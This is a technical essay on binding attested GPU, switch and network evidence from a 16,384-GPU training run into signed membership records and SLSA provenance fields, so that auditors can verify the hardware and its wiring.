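In NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, NVLink connects GPUs across all the servers in a rack. NVIDIA describes evidence for the GB200 generation's switch trays that covers firmware and start-up settings, but none that identifies the GPUs cabled to a tray. Evidence of the rack's wiring would have to come from PDI lists or another source that NVIDIA hasn't described.

NVIDIA calls Vera Rubin NVL72 a "unified security domain" of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the interconnects, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts the entire NVLink fabric and the other connections between its processors. This would protect the hospital group's records against someone who tapped a cable in the rack. The evidence an auditor would receive is less clear. One signed statement could cover the rack, or a verifier could check the 108 processors and a set of switches separately and combine the results, in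 which case the rule for combining them matters as much as the signatures.

NVIDIA's engineers describe this work as unfinished. In the abstract of their June talk on rack attestation, Nertney and Gilson (2026) name three problems they have run into: inconsistent implementations across the industry, gaps in the standards for attestation policy, and the difficulty of binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In a relay attack, a machine without the required hardware forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns that device's answer. In a substitution attack, one component replaces another. PDI lists should expose a single substituted GPU, but an attacker who relayed the challenge to a complete rack would get back a complete and consistent set of lists.

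NVIDIA also offers confidential computing without a VM, for AI labs that run their own dedicated machines. According to NVIDIA, the owner of the infrastructure then stays outside the trust boundary, while the lab's host software and administrators remain trusted. This suits a lab that wants protection from the infrastructure owner, but an auditor checking the lab would have no independent evidence for topology information that only the lab's host software reports.

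### The network between racks

Traffic between racks crosses InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA's network cards and some of its switches can attest, but the evidence concerns the device itself. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers several generations of network card and the NVLink 6 switch chip, describes the purpose as verifying that a device is authentic and has the expected hardware and software state. For InfiniBand switches, the attestation section of the June 2026 manual, NVIDIA's *Attestation*, only refers readers to a page on the switch's TPM. Neither document describes a signed list of neighbours like the one an NVSwitch can provide. An auditor could therefore verify that 16,384 network cards had genuine firmware without learning whether they were connected to anything.

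Operators have detailed maps of their networks, because a misplaced cable can slow down a whole job. To use NVIDIA's cable validation tool, an operator lists the node and port at each end of every planned link, along with the link's protocol. NVIDIA's *Topology Comparison* describes a diagnostic that scans the network, compares it with a design file and logs every mismatch. One entry in its example lists a link from port 1 of a network adapter in the server "dgx1" to port 1 of the switch "dingo-200", with the link's width and speed.

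A developer could put hashes of the design file and the discovered map into the provenance record. That would stop the developer from editing either one later without detection, but it wouldn't show that they were accurate, because the operator can choose the names and runs the diagnostic. MACsec, a standard for encrypting individual Ethernet links, provides slightly better evidence because the devices at both ends have to prove that they hold the same key. But the operator normally controls the keys, and MACsec produces no signed record for outsiders.

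The 2,048 nodes of the example run could therefore supply evidence for 65,536 pairings of GPUs and switches inside the servers. If each GPU has its own network card, at least 16,384 more connections link the servers into a cluster, and an auditor would have to take the operator's word for all of them.

### Measuring a GPU from the outside

Many rented GPUs offer no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a substitute that customers can run without special access. The "topology" in the title is the layout inside a single GPU, so the method doesn't measure NVLink or the network. It could still help an auditor check what kind of GPU did the work, whether it was the same one as before and roughly where it was.

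A GPU has many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), at different distances from each part of its memory. The test program measures how long each SM, one at a time, takes to read from different regions of memory, which produces a grid of delays. A second program reduces the measurements to a short statistical summary and hashes it together with the test code and settings. A verifier can check the hashes and recalculate the conclusion from the summary without owning a GPU.

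The grid was very stable. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the delay for a typical SM varied by 0.09 clock cycles, about 0.025 per cent of the average delay. The grid also differed between types of GPU, so a provider that billed for B200s and supplied V100s would have trouble producing the right pattern. A V100's memory behaved as a single block. The SMs of an H200 fell into two groups of 66 and took 31 more cycles to reach the other group's memory. The SMs of a B200, which consists of two chips in one package, fell into two groups of 74, with a penalty of 30 cycles.

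The evidence for telling individual GPUs apart is much weaker. The test assigned every SM to the correct GPU, but it compared only two GPUs, which were different products with 170 and 188 SMs. For two GPUs of the same model, the paper relies on earlier research. The example run has 16,384 GPUs of one model, so the method would have to distinguish about 134 million pairs.

For location, Alpay and Alpay use the fact that a signal can't travel faster than light, which in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. They measure the round trip between the rented machine and computers at known positions. Each measurement sets a maximum distance:

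distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × ⅔ × speed of light

The shortest round trip measured for the B200, 0.79 milliseconds, puts the machine within 79 km. The combined measurements, excluding one faulty reading out of 169, placed it within 44 km of the data centre the provider named and ruled out all 11 false locations. An earlier test with fewer measuring points was less precise and accepted Reykjavik as well as the true site in Sofia. A dishonest host can add delay but can't remove it, so a short round trip is good evidence that something nearby answered, while a long one proves very little.

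The method has a more basic problem when used for a provenance record. Alpay and Alpay assume that an honest customer runs the test to check a provider, but a developer that trains on its own cluster is both customer and provider. Because no key in the GPU signs the measurements, the developer could make up a set of delays, calculate the summary and produce matching hashes. An auditor would have to run the test in person or find some way to make sure the developer ran it faithfully.

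The certificate method may also not work well with confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts fine-grained timing on the GPU to stop attackers from learning secrets from small delays. One GPU timer remained usable in their tests, but the certificate method depends on timing differences of a few cycles. Alpay and Alpay intended the method for GPUs without attestation.

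### Wiring and ranks

Even a signed map of every cable in the cluster wouldn't show an auditor how the developer divided the model among the GPUs. Training software gives each GPU process a number called a rank and sorts the ranks into groups that work together. These groups form the job's logical layout, which no attestation evidence from the hardware contains.

Suppose the example run arranges its model as Meta did, in 128 copies of a 16-section pipeline with eight GPUs per section. Suppose also that the software numbers ranks, copies and sections from zero, and assigns the 16,384 ranks in order, filling one section and then one copy at a time. Rank 5,000 is then the first GPU in section 1 of copy 39. If the scheduler also fills the nodes in order, that GPU is in node 625. The developer could change either ordering in software without rewiring the cluster.

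A model's layout across GPUs can change without changing the physical evidence. On their one server, Asad and Grunseid ran one model with every layer split across all eight GPUs and another whose attention layers, which relate words in a text to one another, were not split. The GPU and switch identities and the PDI lists would have been the same for both. But the layout strongly affects communication. In one pair of tests, as the input grew longer, the overhead of confidential mode rose from 9 to 14.5 per cent in a model with split attention layers and fell from 11 to about 2 per cent in a model whose attention layers were not split, although the two models also differed in size and in the number of GPUs they used.

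A provenance record therefore needs separate entries for the wiring and the layout, each with its source. The wiring inside a node can come from signed PDI lists. The layout must come from the training configuration and the launcher's table of ranks, which can change independently. When a standby server replaces a failed one, eight ranks move to different GPUs, but the model is still divided the same way. Every rank can also get a new role on the same hardware if engineers change the number of pipeline sections.

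## Binding thousands of changing nodes to one training run

Suppose the auditor has valid evidence from every device in the example run, and the PDI lists match in all 2,048 nodes. The files would look the same if half of the nodes had been training a different model, or if the developer had collected the reports over several months from machines that never ran together. To describe one cluster, the record must link each device to a node and each node to the run, and show which nodes failed and which replaced them.

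This section proposes a design that is not a published standard. Most of its parts come from systems built for other purposes, such as renting out GPUs.

### From twelve devices to one node

The binding starts with the confidential VM, which can challenge the GPUs and switches in its node and can also ask the host processor to sign data of its choice. AMD's attestation report has a 64-byte field for such data, like Intel's quote. Besides a random number or the hash of a public key, a VM can put there the hash of a longer document with further claims, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology. A training node needs all three, and they fit if the VM proceeds as follows:

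1. A coordinator, the service that admits nodes to the run, sends the VM a fresh 32-byte random number.
2. The VM generates a key pair, the node key, and keeps the private half in its encrypted memory.
3. The VM hashes the random number together with the public node key, and challenges its GPUs and NVSwitches with the result.
4. It writes a manifest, a short document with the run identifier, a hash of the training configuration, the public node key and a hash of each device's evidence.
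5. It puts the manifest's hash in the first 32 bytes of the field and the coordinator's random number in the other 32, and requests a quote.
6. It sends the quote, the manifest and the device evidence to the coordinator.

If someone later swaps one GPU's report for another, the new report won't match the hash in the manifest. Editing the manifest to match would change the manifest's own hash, which the processor has already signed. The third step prevents a report that a GPU signed for one node from being used in another node's manifest, because the challenge in the report includes the first node's key. None of these steps stops a machine from relaying the challenge to GPUs elsewhere. The run identifier is a string that the VM's software wrote, so it is only as trustworthy as that software.

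At least two systems from 2026 include GPU evidence in the processor's quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026) describes a commercial service that rents out GPUs in servers belonging to anonymous owners. Each VM collects NVIDIA's signed report on its GPUs, adds details of the node, and embeds both in the user-data field of its Intel quote. The field is only 64 bytes, far shorter than a full GPU report, so it presumably holds a hash.

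*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype with one Intel host and one H100. The prototype's quote covers the requested operation, the challenge, the GPU's attestation token, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. Producing the token and the quote took about a second. The VM requests the quote after the job finishes, so the quote can include a hash of the trained model. The nodes of a large run could similarly request a new quote whenever they save a checkpoint, although the prototype's test of full training used only the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

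Intel's verification service links the VM's results to the GPUs' in a composite token signed by Intel rather than the processor. Intel also allows the GPU server to be "local or remote". The composite token alone therefore doesn't show that the GPUs were in the same machine as the VM. A developer could build the nested manifest first and then send everything to Intel, which would give the record both links.

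The draft format from Poirier and colleagues could replace a custom manifest. A token in this format can stand alone or be embedded in the host platform's token. The draft doesn't cover moving a running VM between hosts, so the coordinator should treat such a move as one node leaving and another joining.

### Admission to the run

A node can attest to its own devices, but only the coordinator, which receives every request, can detect whether another node has presented the same ones. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a comparable service for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs on clusters. The service attests each new machine in the usual way and also requires a minimum firmware version. If the machine passes, the service issues a certificate for a key the machine has just generated. Other machines in the cluster accept connections only from holders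 of such certificates. On machines with GPUs, the service checks the GPU evidence along with the processor's.

In C8s, the coordinator itself runs in confidential VMs, so outsiders can verify its software through attestation too. This is essential in a training run because the developer would normally operate the coordinator and could otherwise change its software to admit nodes that had never attested. The auditor has to approve the coordinator's launch measurement as well as the nodes'.

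A training coordinator should also confirm that the run identifier and configuration hash are the expected ones, and that the node has eight GPUs and four switches with matching PDI lists. It should keep a table of the UEIDs in all admitted nodes. If node 1,500 presents a GPU that the table already lists under node 12, the coordinator rejects the node. Without this check, a developer with 1,024 real nodes could admit each one, restart its VM and admit it again under a new key, producing a record of 2,048 nodes. Because NVIDIA doesn't document how it derives the UEID, the coordinator should compare the device identity certificates too.

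Some duplicates will be harmless. For example, a server that crashes and reboots comes back with the same eight GPUs but a new node key, while the table still lists the GPUs under the old key. The coordinator has to retire the old entry before it readmits the node, perhaps after a minute without a response under the old key.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of a second copy of the same VM. Each VM gets an identifier when it starts. A central service receives the reports from the VM and its GPUs, marks both as attested and issues a signing key. According to the paper, this guarantees a single instance of the VM. A component inside the VM's operating system then uses the key to sign a hash of the running machine-learning program. This would be useful in a training run, because developers usually load their training code after the VM has booted,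 when the launch measurement no longer changes.

Admission adds little delay if the verification services respond promptly, and restarts are already slow. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that loading a checkpoint after a restart took 33 minutes on average on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Verification is hardest at the start of the run, when 2,048 nodes request it at once. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service responds slowly, the random number may expire before the request finishes, and that NVIDIA may throttle customers who don't supply an access key. Intel can run NVIDIA's verifier locally instead, but this still requires fetching reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

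### Why nodes come and go

Meta's Llama 3 log, the best-known record of failures in a large run, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about 3.8 a day for every 1,000 servers. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had a lower rate of 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers. They attribute 78 per cent of those interruptions to hardware. GPU memory was the most common cause, with 155 of the 678 interruptions they classify, followed by devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections, with 122. The example run would have about 700 unexpected interruptions in 90 days at the older rate and about 420 at the newer rate.

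An interruption doesn't always change which machines take part. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in training jobs, separates software failures, which operators can often clear by restarting processes, from hardware faults, which require them to repair, replace or exclude equipment. Faults in the operating system's kernel fall in between. Salpekar and colleagues found that these usually went away when the server rebooted. A reboot brings back the same GPUs but would start a new confidential VM.

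The best figures on how often machines change come from two ByteDance jobs on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs. One job trained a conventional model for three months, and the other spent a month training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Wan and colleagues list how their system resolved each incident.

| How the incident ended | Conventional model | Mixture-of-experts model |
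|---|---|---|
| The system removed one or more machines | 143 | 80 |
| Engineers changed the code on the same machines | 20 | 31 |
| The system went back to an earlier version of the code | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 175 | 125 |

In the first job, 82 per cent of incidents removed machines, compared with 64 per cent in the second. If the example run had 420 interruptions, about 340 would remove machines at the higher rate.

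Far fewer machines than that could be new to the run, because repaired machines return and the same few tend to fail again. Lablup followed 224 sessions over 73 days on a cluster of 63 nodes, where each large job used 60. Three nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Operators often kept a suspect node out by giving it a separate small job, and since the cluster had only three spares, the membership of the large jobs hardly changed. Meta also traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers.

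Other practices replace more machines than are faulty. ByteDance's system can evict a group of eight machines on suspicion, though usually only one or two of them are faulty. Replacing all eight with new machines would bring 64 new GPUs into the run, although only 8 or 16 of the evicted GPUs were in faulty machines.

### Membership intervals and re-attestation

A membership interval is a stretch of the run during which the set of nodes did not change. The coordinator closes one interval and opens the next whenever it admits or retires a node. Some interruptions need new evidence even though the same servers carry on:

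| Event | GPUs | What the coordinator should require |
|---|---|---|
| The training process crashes and restarts in the same VM | Same | Proof that the VM still holds its node key |
| Engineers change the code or configuration | Same | A new manifest and quote from every node |
| A server reboots | Usually the same | Full attestation of that node, with a new node key |
| A standby replaces a failed server | Eight new ones | Full attestation of the standby and retirement of the failed node |

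The first two events leave the interval open, but the other two start a new one because the coordinator has to retire one node key and admit another.

For each interval, the coordinator signs a record with its start and end times, the number of nodes, and the training step and checkpoint hash at each end. The step numbers are necessary because a cluster can assemble without training anything. On Lablup's cluster, only 13 of the 104 sessions that people started by hand reached training. One job trained for 25 hours, stopped, and then failed 30 automatic restarts in a row. With attestation, each failed restart could have produced a full set of valid reports. An interval that begins and ends at the same step shouldn't count towards the work that went into the model.

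Between these events, a node could lose a GPU or stop contributing without the coordinator detecting it immediately. Patidar and colleagues have every VM attest again about every 72 minutes, with a fresh random number each time, and mark a node as offline if it fails. A 90-day run would require 1,800 rounds per node, or about 3.7 million quotes in total. A repeat quote shows that the VM still exists and can still reach its GPUs, which limits how long a missing device can go undetected, but it doesn't show what the VM did since the last quote.

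Their system also ties each VM to the internet address from which it first attested. If the address changes, the VM can no longer unlock its disk, which discourages owners from moving it to other hardware. An internet address would be a poor identifier for a training node, because the developer assigns the addresses inside its own cluster.

Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate with 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes. This is nearly three times the rate expected from scaling up their 32,000-GPU job, assuming eight GPUs per server, so failures may increase faster than cluster size. If the whole job stopped for each failure, recovery would take 10 of every 18 minutes.

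One solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its replica drops out and restarts while the others continue. In tests on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. The calculated share of time spent training rises from 44 to 80 per cent.

One failure then changes the membership twice, when the replica leaves and when it returns. The returning replica spends one step copying the model from the others. During that step it sends a gradient of zero (the gradient is the correction each replica computes from its data), so it takes part in the exchange without having trained on anything. A coordinator that tracked only which nodes were connected would wrongly count thousands of GPUs as training during that step, though the error is small because a step takes about 20 seconds. In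 this design, the replicas already report their step numbers to a shared service at the start of every step, and the coordinator could use those reports to set interval boundaries.

### Four meanings of "number of GPUs"

A statement that a model "was trained on 16,384 GPUs" could refer to at least four quantities. The figures below assume the example run lasts 90 days, keeps eight nodes on standby, and replaces 100 of its 2,048 nodes with nodes that had not taken part before.

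| Count | What it includes | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated | Every GPU that the scheduler reserves for the job, including standbys | 16,448 |
| Attested at once | GPUs in the admitted nodes during one interval | 16,384 |
| Distinct over the run | Every different GPU that belonged to at least one interval | 17,184 |
| GPU-hours | The GPUs in each interval multiplied by its length, added up | About 35.4 million |

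The third figure is the original 16,384 GPUs plus the 800 in the 100 new nodes. It would rise by only one if a technician replaced a single GPU, and not at all if a repaired node came back with its old GPUs. Standby nodes that never joined the run don't count.

Someone judging whether the run could have finished in 90 days needs the number of GPUs attested at the same time. The hospital group should care most about the number of distinct GPUs, because any GPU that took part may have had patient records in its memory. GPU-hours are the best measure of how much computing the developer used. Multiplying the number of distinct GPUs by the length of the run would overstate that total by 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about 5 per cent.

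GPU-hours also include time the GPUs spent waiting. Wan and colleagues report that up to 97 per cent of the time in the three-month job was productive. At that rate, about 34.3 million of the example run's GPU-hours would have gone into training.

The number attested at once can change during a run, as the GPU count did in Meta's run. A record should therefore give it for each interval, or at least its highest and lowest values. The allocated count is the least reliable because it comes from the scheduler, and it can be ambiguous even to the operator. Lablup's cluster, for example, had 504 GPUs, and its large jobs used 480. The other 24 were nominally spares, but some often ran small jobs.

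### A short commitment to a long list

The device inventory is the full list of attested devices that took part in the training run. At an assumed 5 kB per GPU, the evidence for 16,384 GPUs is about 82 MB, and the real figure could well be higher. That is small compared with a checkpoint but awkward to put in a signed JSON statement that customers download and read. The developer can instead publish an inventory commitment, a short hash that binds the developer to the exact list without including it.

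A Merkle tree is a standard way to compute such a hash. The coordinator first hashes each GPU's entry to make a leaf. It then joins the leaves in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry would change the root. The example run has 16,384 (2^14) leaves, so computing the root takes 14 rounds of pairing.

People who build a tree from the same devices will get the same root only if they agree on the format. One workable version, with SHA-256 as the hash function H, is:

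leaf = H(0 ‖ device certificate hash ‖ node key hash ‖ evidence hash)

parent = H(1 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The symbol ‖ means that one value follows directly after another. The 0 and 1 are single bytes that prevent anyone from passing off a hash from the middle of the tree as a leaf. Each of the three hashes in a leaf is 32 bytes long:

- The first is the hash of the GPU's device identity certificate, which should stay the same throughout the run.
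- The second is the hash of the public node key, which shows which VM presented the GPU.
- The third is the hash of the GPU's report, its certificates and the verifier's token, which includes the UEID.

The leaves contain no random salt, which would matter for privacy but not for counting.

The coordinator sorts the entries in ascending order of device certificate hash before it builds the tree. If a GPU appears twice, its entries are adjacent, so duplicates are easy to find. Sorting also lets the developer prove that a GPU was absent. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's certificate two years later, the developer could show the two adjacent entries between which its hash would have fallen. This proof works only if the whole list is sorted, so a reader has to check the full list or trust that the coordinator's software sorted it correctly.

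Sorting by node would put a node's eight GPUs together in one small branch, so 11 hashes would be enough to prove that the whole node belonged to the run. Sorting by certificate scatters them across the tree, but it seems the better choice here because the count of distinct GPUs depends on recognising the same GPU in different intervals.

To prove that one GPU was on the list, the developer supplies its entry and the 14 hashes that the auditor needs to recompute the root. The auditor hashes the entry, then combines the result with each of the 14 hashes in turn, hashing at every step. If the final value equals the published root, the GPU was on the list. The auditor could choose a few GPUs at random during a visit to the data centre and ask for a proof for each.

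| What the developer provides | Size for one interval | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| All the GPU evidence | About 82 MB | Every signature, certificate and measurement |
| All the entries, without the evidence | About 1.6 MB | The number of GPUs, duplicates and changes between intervals |
| The root | 32 bytes | Nothing until the developer provides more |
| One entry and its proof, in addition to the root | 96 + 448 bytes | That this GPU was on the list |

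A tree that also included the NVSwitches and VMs would have 26,624 leaves. Each proof would need 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, and the format would need a rule for filling the empty leaf positions.

The root doesn't contain the evidence, so the developer has to archive the evidence separately. If the archive is lost, nobody can check the root. The number of leaves also can't be determined from the root alone, so the coordinator has to state the count in the interval record it signs.

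### One root per interval

Each interval gets its own tree, and the sequence of roots records the history of the cluster. When a standby replaces a failed node, eight new entries replace eight old ones in the list. Sorting the list then moves many of the other entries, so the coordinator rebuilds the whole tree. That takes about 33,000 hashes, which an ordinary processor can compute in well under a second.

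If the example run had 340 removals and each one opened a new interval, the history would consist of 341 roots, or about 11 kB. Most nodes carry over from one interval to the next with the same evidence, so the archive behind the roots needs only the original 82 MB plus about 40 kB for each node that joins or returns. That comes to less than 100 MB, compared with about 28 GB if all the evidence were stored again for every interval. Keeping the evidence from every 72-minute check as well would add nearly 150 GB, so a developer might keep only the hashes of those checks and the coordinator's verdicts.

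Two different roots show that something changed but not how much, because replacing either one node or the whole cluster produces a completely different root. The interval record should therefore also state how many nodes joined and left, and how many distinct GPUs have taken part so far. An auditor can confirm these numbers by comparing the sorted lists, which are 1.6 MB each.

Each record should also contain the hash of the one before it. If the developer deleted the record for interval 57, the hash in the record for interval 58 would match no remaining record. Deleting records from the end of the run would leave no such gap, so the last record has to contain the hash of the final checkpoint, which the buyer can compare with the files they received.

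## Which provenance fields can hold hardware identity and topology

When the example run ends, the coordinator has 341 interval records, each with the root of a device list, and an archive of the evidence behind them. The hospital group receives a checkpoint and a SLSA provenance statement. The current version of SLSA, 1.2, has no field for hardware, and neither does the working draft as of October 2026, so the developer has to put the hardware facts in fields meant for software builds. A fact in the wrong field can make a good checkpoint fail verification or let a false entry through unchecked.

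The SLSA predicate describes a build's inputs in buildDefinition and one execution of the build in runDetails. The buildDefinition field holds the build type, two sets of parameters and the files the build used. The runDetails field holds the builder, the start and end times, and any extra files. At the lowest build level, SLSA requires only the build type, the external parameters and the builder's identifier, so a statement about a 16,384-GPU run can be valid without mentioning GPUs.

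### The builder as a trust domain

The `builder.id` field holds a URI that stands for everything a reader must trust to run the build faithfully and record it, including the software, the hardware and the people who operate them. This field alone is meant to determine the SLSA build level.

A reader's software looks up the URI in a list rather than analysing it. Each entry pairs a signing key with a builder and gives the highest build level the reader will accept from that pair. In SLSA's sample list, one builder claims level 3, but the reader trusts it only to level 2. An unlisted pair gets level 1 at most.

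This is why builder.id shouldn't name a GPU. One URI can't identify 16,384 devices, and if the developer issued a separate statement for each GPU, the hospital group would need 17,184 entries in its list by the end of the run, all for the single decision to trust this developer's cluster. Each repair that brought in a new GPU would also break verification until somebody updated the list. Alauda, which sells a container platform, warns its users about a similar problem: after a change of builder.id, the policy blocks older images until the user runs the pipeline again. That may take minutes for a container image, but the example training run took 90 days.

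The rule goes back at least to version 0.2 of the format, where SLSA required the builder's identity to "reflect the trust base that consumers care about". The level of detail is a judgement call. GitHub's own build machines might share one identity because readers trust or distrust GitHub as a whole, but machines supplied by customers might each need their own because not every reader trusts every customer. The same page gives a sample GitLab URI that ends in the number of an individual runner, the program that carries out build jobs. Identifying each runner makes sense if runners belong to different people, but one developer controls all 2,048 nodes of the example run.

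Other builders use broader identities. The tool that SLSA maintains for GitHub puts the address and version of a trusted workflow in builder.id. SignPath, a code-signing service, forms its URIs from the name of the build system, the build level and the SLSA version.

For the example run, the trust domain is the developer's confidential training service, including the coordinator, its admission rules and the staff who run it. SLSA requires a different builder.id for each mode of operation with different security, and recommends a different signing identity. A developer who trains some models in confidential mode and others without it therefore needs two builder.id URIs. The hospital group also cares which data centre ran the training, so a separate URI for each site would be reasonable, although the location would still be only the developer's claim.

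The URI should lead to documentation that explains what the URI covers, how accurate and complete the fields are, and what any extension fields mean. The documentation should also list fields that the customer's job fills in and the platform does not check, such as the table of ranks in a training run. The developer can use the documentation to explain which hardware entries come from signed tokens and which come from scheduler logs.

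If the coordinator runs in a confidential VM and generates a new signing key whenever it restarts, a reader who listed the old key will reject the next statement. An entry in SLSA's sample list would suit this case better. It accepts any key that a certificate ties to a named identity, so the coordinator can change keys without changing its identity.

### Versions and the builder's own files

The builder object has two optional fields. The first, builder.version, maps the names of the platform's components to their versions. It suits the release numbers of the coordinator and the verifier. It can also hold the GPU driver version if every node used the same driver throughout.

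Driver and firmware versions are safer in the interval records because the map allows only one string per component. If engineers update the driver in week six, the run has two correct versions. Entering only the last one would misdescribe the weeks before the update, and joining both into one string would make exact comparisons fail.

The other field, builderDependencies, lists files that the orchestrating software uses outside the workload. Under SLSA, these should not affect the build but might affect the provenance or its security. The coordinator's software image, the firmware hashes the coordinator accepted, and the certificate status responses it received from NVIDIA belong here.

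GPUs don't fit this definition because they run the workload. The VM image of the training nodes doesn't fit either, and a developer who listed it as a builder dependency would be claiming that it had no influence on the weights.

### Requested hardware and assigned hardware

SLSA separates parameters by who controls them. Those in externalParameters come from outside the builder, so readers have to check them. At build level 3, the list must be complete. Under SLSA's guidance on assessing build platforms, a user's instructions for setting up the machine are external parameters, so a research team's request to the training service for 2,048 nodes is one too, even though the number describes hardware.

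A buyer's software should reject any external parameter it doesn't recognise, so a device list among the external parameters could make every buyer's check fail. SLSA recommends moving settings into a configuration file and recording only where that file came from, so that a buyer who approves the file also approves its contents. The requested node count can go in that file. A buyer who doesn't mind how many nodes the team requested can also accept a range of values.

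The builder sets the values in internalParameters. Under SLSA, they are for debugging, incident response and handling vulnerabilities. The GPU model and the number of GPUs and switches per node fit well in this field. If NVIDIA announced a fault in one GPU model that silently corrupts arithmetic, a buyer could search the field to find the affected checkpoints.

According to SLSA, nobody needs to verify internal parameters, because readers already trust the platform. That reasoning is weak when the seller operates the platform. A seller who trained on cheaper GPUs could enter "H100" and still pass standard verification. The entry is useful as a label, but the auditor has to compare it with the hardware model in the signed tokens.

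Both sets of parameters describe inputs, but the number of GPUs that attested is an outcome of the run. If the parameters listed only "16,384", a reader couldn't tell which count it was. SLSA also advises against using the same name in both sets, so the requested and assigned node counts shouldn't both be called "nodeCount".

SLSA prefers simple string values in these fields and suggests omitting anything that is the same in every build of a given type. A build type that covered only eight-GPU Hopper nodes could therefore omit the per-node counts. But an auditor reading an old statement after the documentation had disappeared would then not have those counts, so recording them seems worthwhile even though it adds a few bytes.

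### What became of the environment field

In version 0.2 of SLSA provenance, hardware details fit most naturally in the invocation.environment field, which held builder-controlled inputs that someone might need to reproduce the build. Builders were supposed to keep this field small, including an item only if it was part of the platform's public interface, affected the build and couldn't be worked out from the rest of the record. The specification ruled out a dump of all environment variables, as well as the hostname unless it was part of the public interface.

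The examples on the same page follow this advice unevenly. The GitHub example includes the processor architecture and a run number, and the GitLab example includes the runner's name, which is close to a hostname. By the old test, a GPU model would qualify if customers could choose it, because different models can round numbers differently. The serial numbers of 16,384 GPUs would not qualify, because swapping one healthy GPU for another of the same model shouldn't affect the result.

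Version 1.0 moved the contents of this field to internalParameters, which two release candidates had called systemParameters. The definition in version 1.2 no longer includes the warning about hostnames, so a developer could now record hostnames without breaking a rule. The old reasons for omitting them still apply. An outside reader can't check a hostname, and the developer can give the same name to a different machine.

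SLSA also removed a flag that let a builder declare the environment list complete. Completeness now depends on the guarantees in the documentation for builder.id. Without such a guarantee, a statement that lists one GPU model may omit another.

### Files the run depended on

The resolvedDependencies field is an unordered list of artifacts that the build needed. SLSA defines an artifact as an unchanging block of data, usually identified by a hash. The training code, the list of training data and the nodes' VM image qualify. The cluster's network design file also qualifies if the launcher read it to place the ranks.

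A GPU can't be hashed because it isn't data. A developer could instead list the hashes of 16,384 device certificates as dependencies, but these would identify the certificate files, which the training job never needed as input. SLSA also encourages readers to look for each dependency's own provenance, and no chip comes with SLSA build provenance. A verifier that reports how many dependencies reached each build level would have thousands of entries it couldn't grade, alongside perhaps a few dozen real dependencies.

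The list can't represent wiring either, because it has no order and no links between entries. SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, so an auditor couldn't conclude from a missing certificate that the GPU wasn't used.

### Records made during the run

The metadata object has an invocation ID, a start time and an end time. The invocation ID should be unique worldwide, so it is a good place for the run identifier that every node wrote into its manifest. An auditor can then use the ID to match any manifest in the archive to the provenance. Encoding the cluster's name or size in the ID would achieve little, because software that reads the provenance treats the ID as an arbitrary string by default.

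The two times cover the run as a whole, so they don't tell a reader whether the cluster was at full size throughout.

The byproducts field lists files that the run generated besides its output. SLSA gives logs and the final resolved configuration as examples. It advises against listing every intermediate file and prefers those that someone may need later and can't easily reproduce. Attestation evidence meets both conditions. After a node reboots, its old key is gone, so nobody can obtain another report with the same key and random number.

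The inventory commitment belongs in a byproduct entry, but if it is the root of a hash tree, it shouldn't be labelled "sha256". A reader will expect a digest with that label to match the SHA-256 hash of a file, and the root doesn't match the hash of any file, even if the coordinator used SHA-256 at every step. Someone who downloaded the device list and hashed it would get a different value and might conclude that the developer had altered the list.

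The simplest solution is to put all 341 interval records into one history file and hash that file in the normal way. Changing any device list would then change the file's hash, so this one hash can serve as the inventory commitment for the whole run. The auditor needs the history file before checking any individual GPU, but the file is only about 170 kB, assuming 500 bytes per record.

### Extension fields

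SLSA allows extension fields in any JSON object of the predicate. Their names should follow the pattern `<vendor>_<fieldname>`. Readers ignore extension fields they don't recognize, so these fields must not change the meaning of a standard field. For example, a developer can't add one to explain that the end time leaves out the last stage of training.

Deleting an extension also shouldn't turn a rejection into an acceptance, so hardware extensions work best as positive claims that a buyer's policy requires. Suppose the developer adds a field called lab_unprotectedNodes with the value 12, and the hospital group rejects any checkpoint for which that number is above zero. Software that doesn't recognise the field will accept the same checkpoint. The developer should count the protected nodes instead, and the hospital group should require the number to be 2,048, so that a checkpoint without the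 field fails.

### The draft Build Environment track

SLSA's levels belong to separate tracks, each for a different kind of threat. The Build track, which covers provenance, takes the machine that runs the build on trust. SLSA's *Tracks* describes a further track for detecting tampering with that machine. As of early December 2026 it was still a working draft. The newest published text, SLSA's *Build Environment track*, has four levels:

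| Level | Requirement | Root of trust |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Signed provenance for the VM or container image | The image's signed provenance |
| L2 | Attested start-up of the build environment | The hypervisor or container orchestrator |
| L3 | Start-up attested by hardware | The machine's hardware |

At L2, a program called the build agent obtains a signed quote after the VM boots. When the platform later assigns a build to the VM, the agent signs a second document that binds the boot quote to the build ID, a permanent identifier for that one execution. L3 adds a quote for the host's boot, and SLSA expects this level to require a confidential VM in practice. The node manifests of the example run serve much the same purpose. The boot evidence and the provenance statement would refer to the same run if the developer used one value for the build ID, the run identifier and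 the invocation ID.

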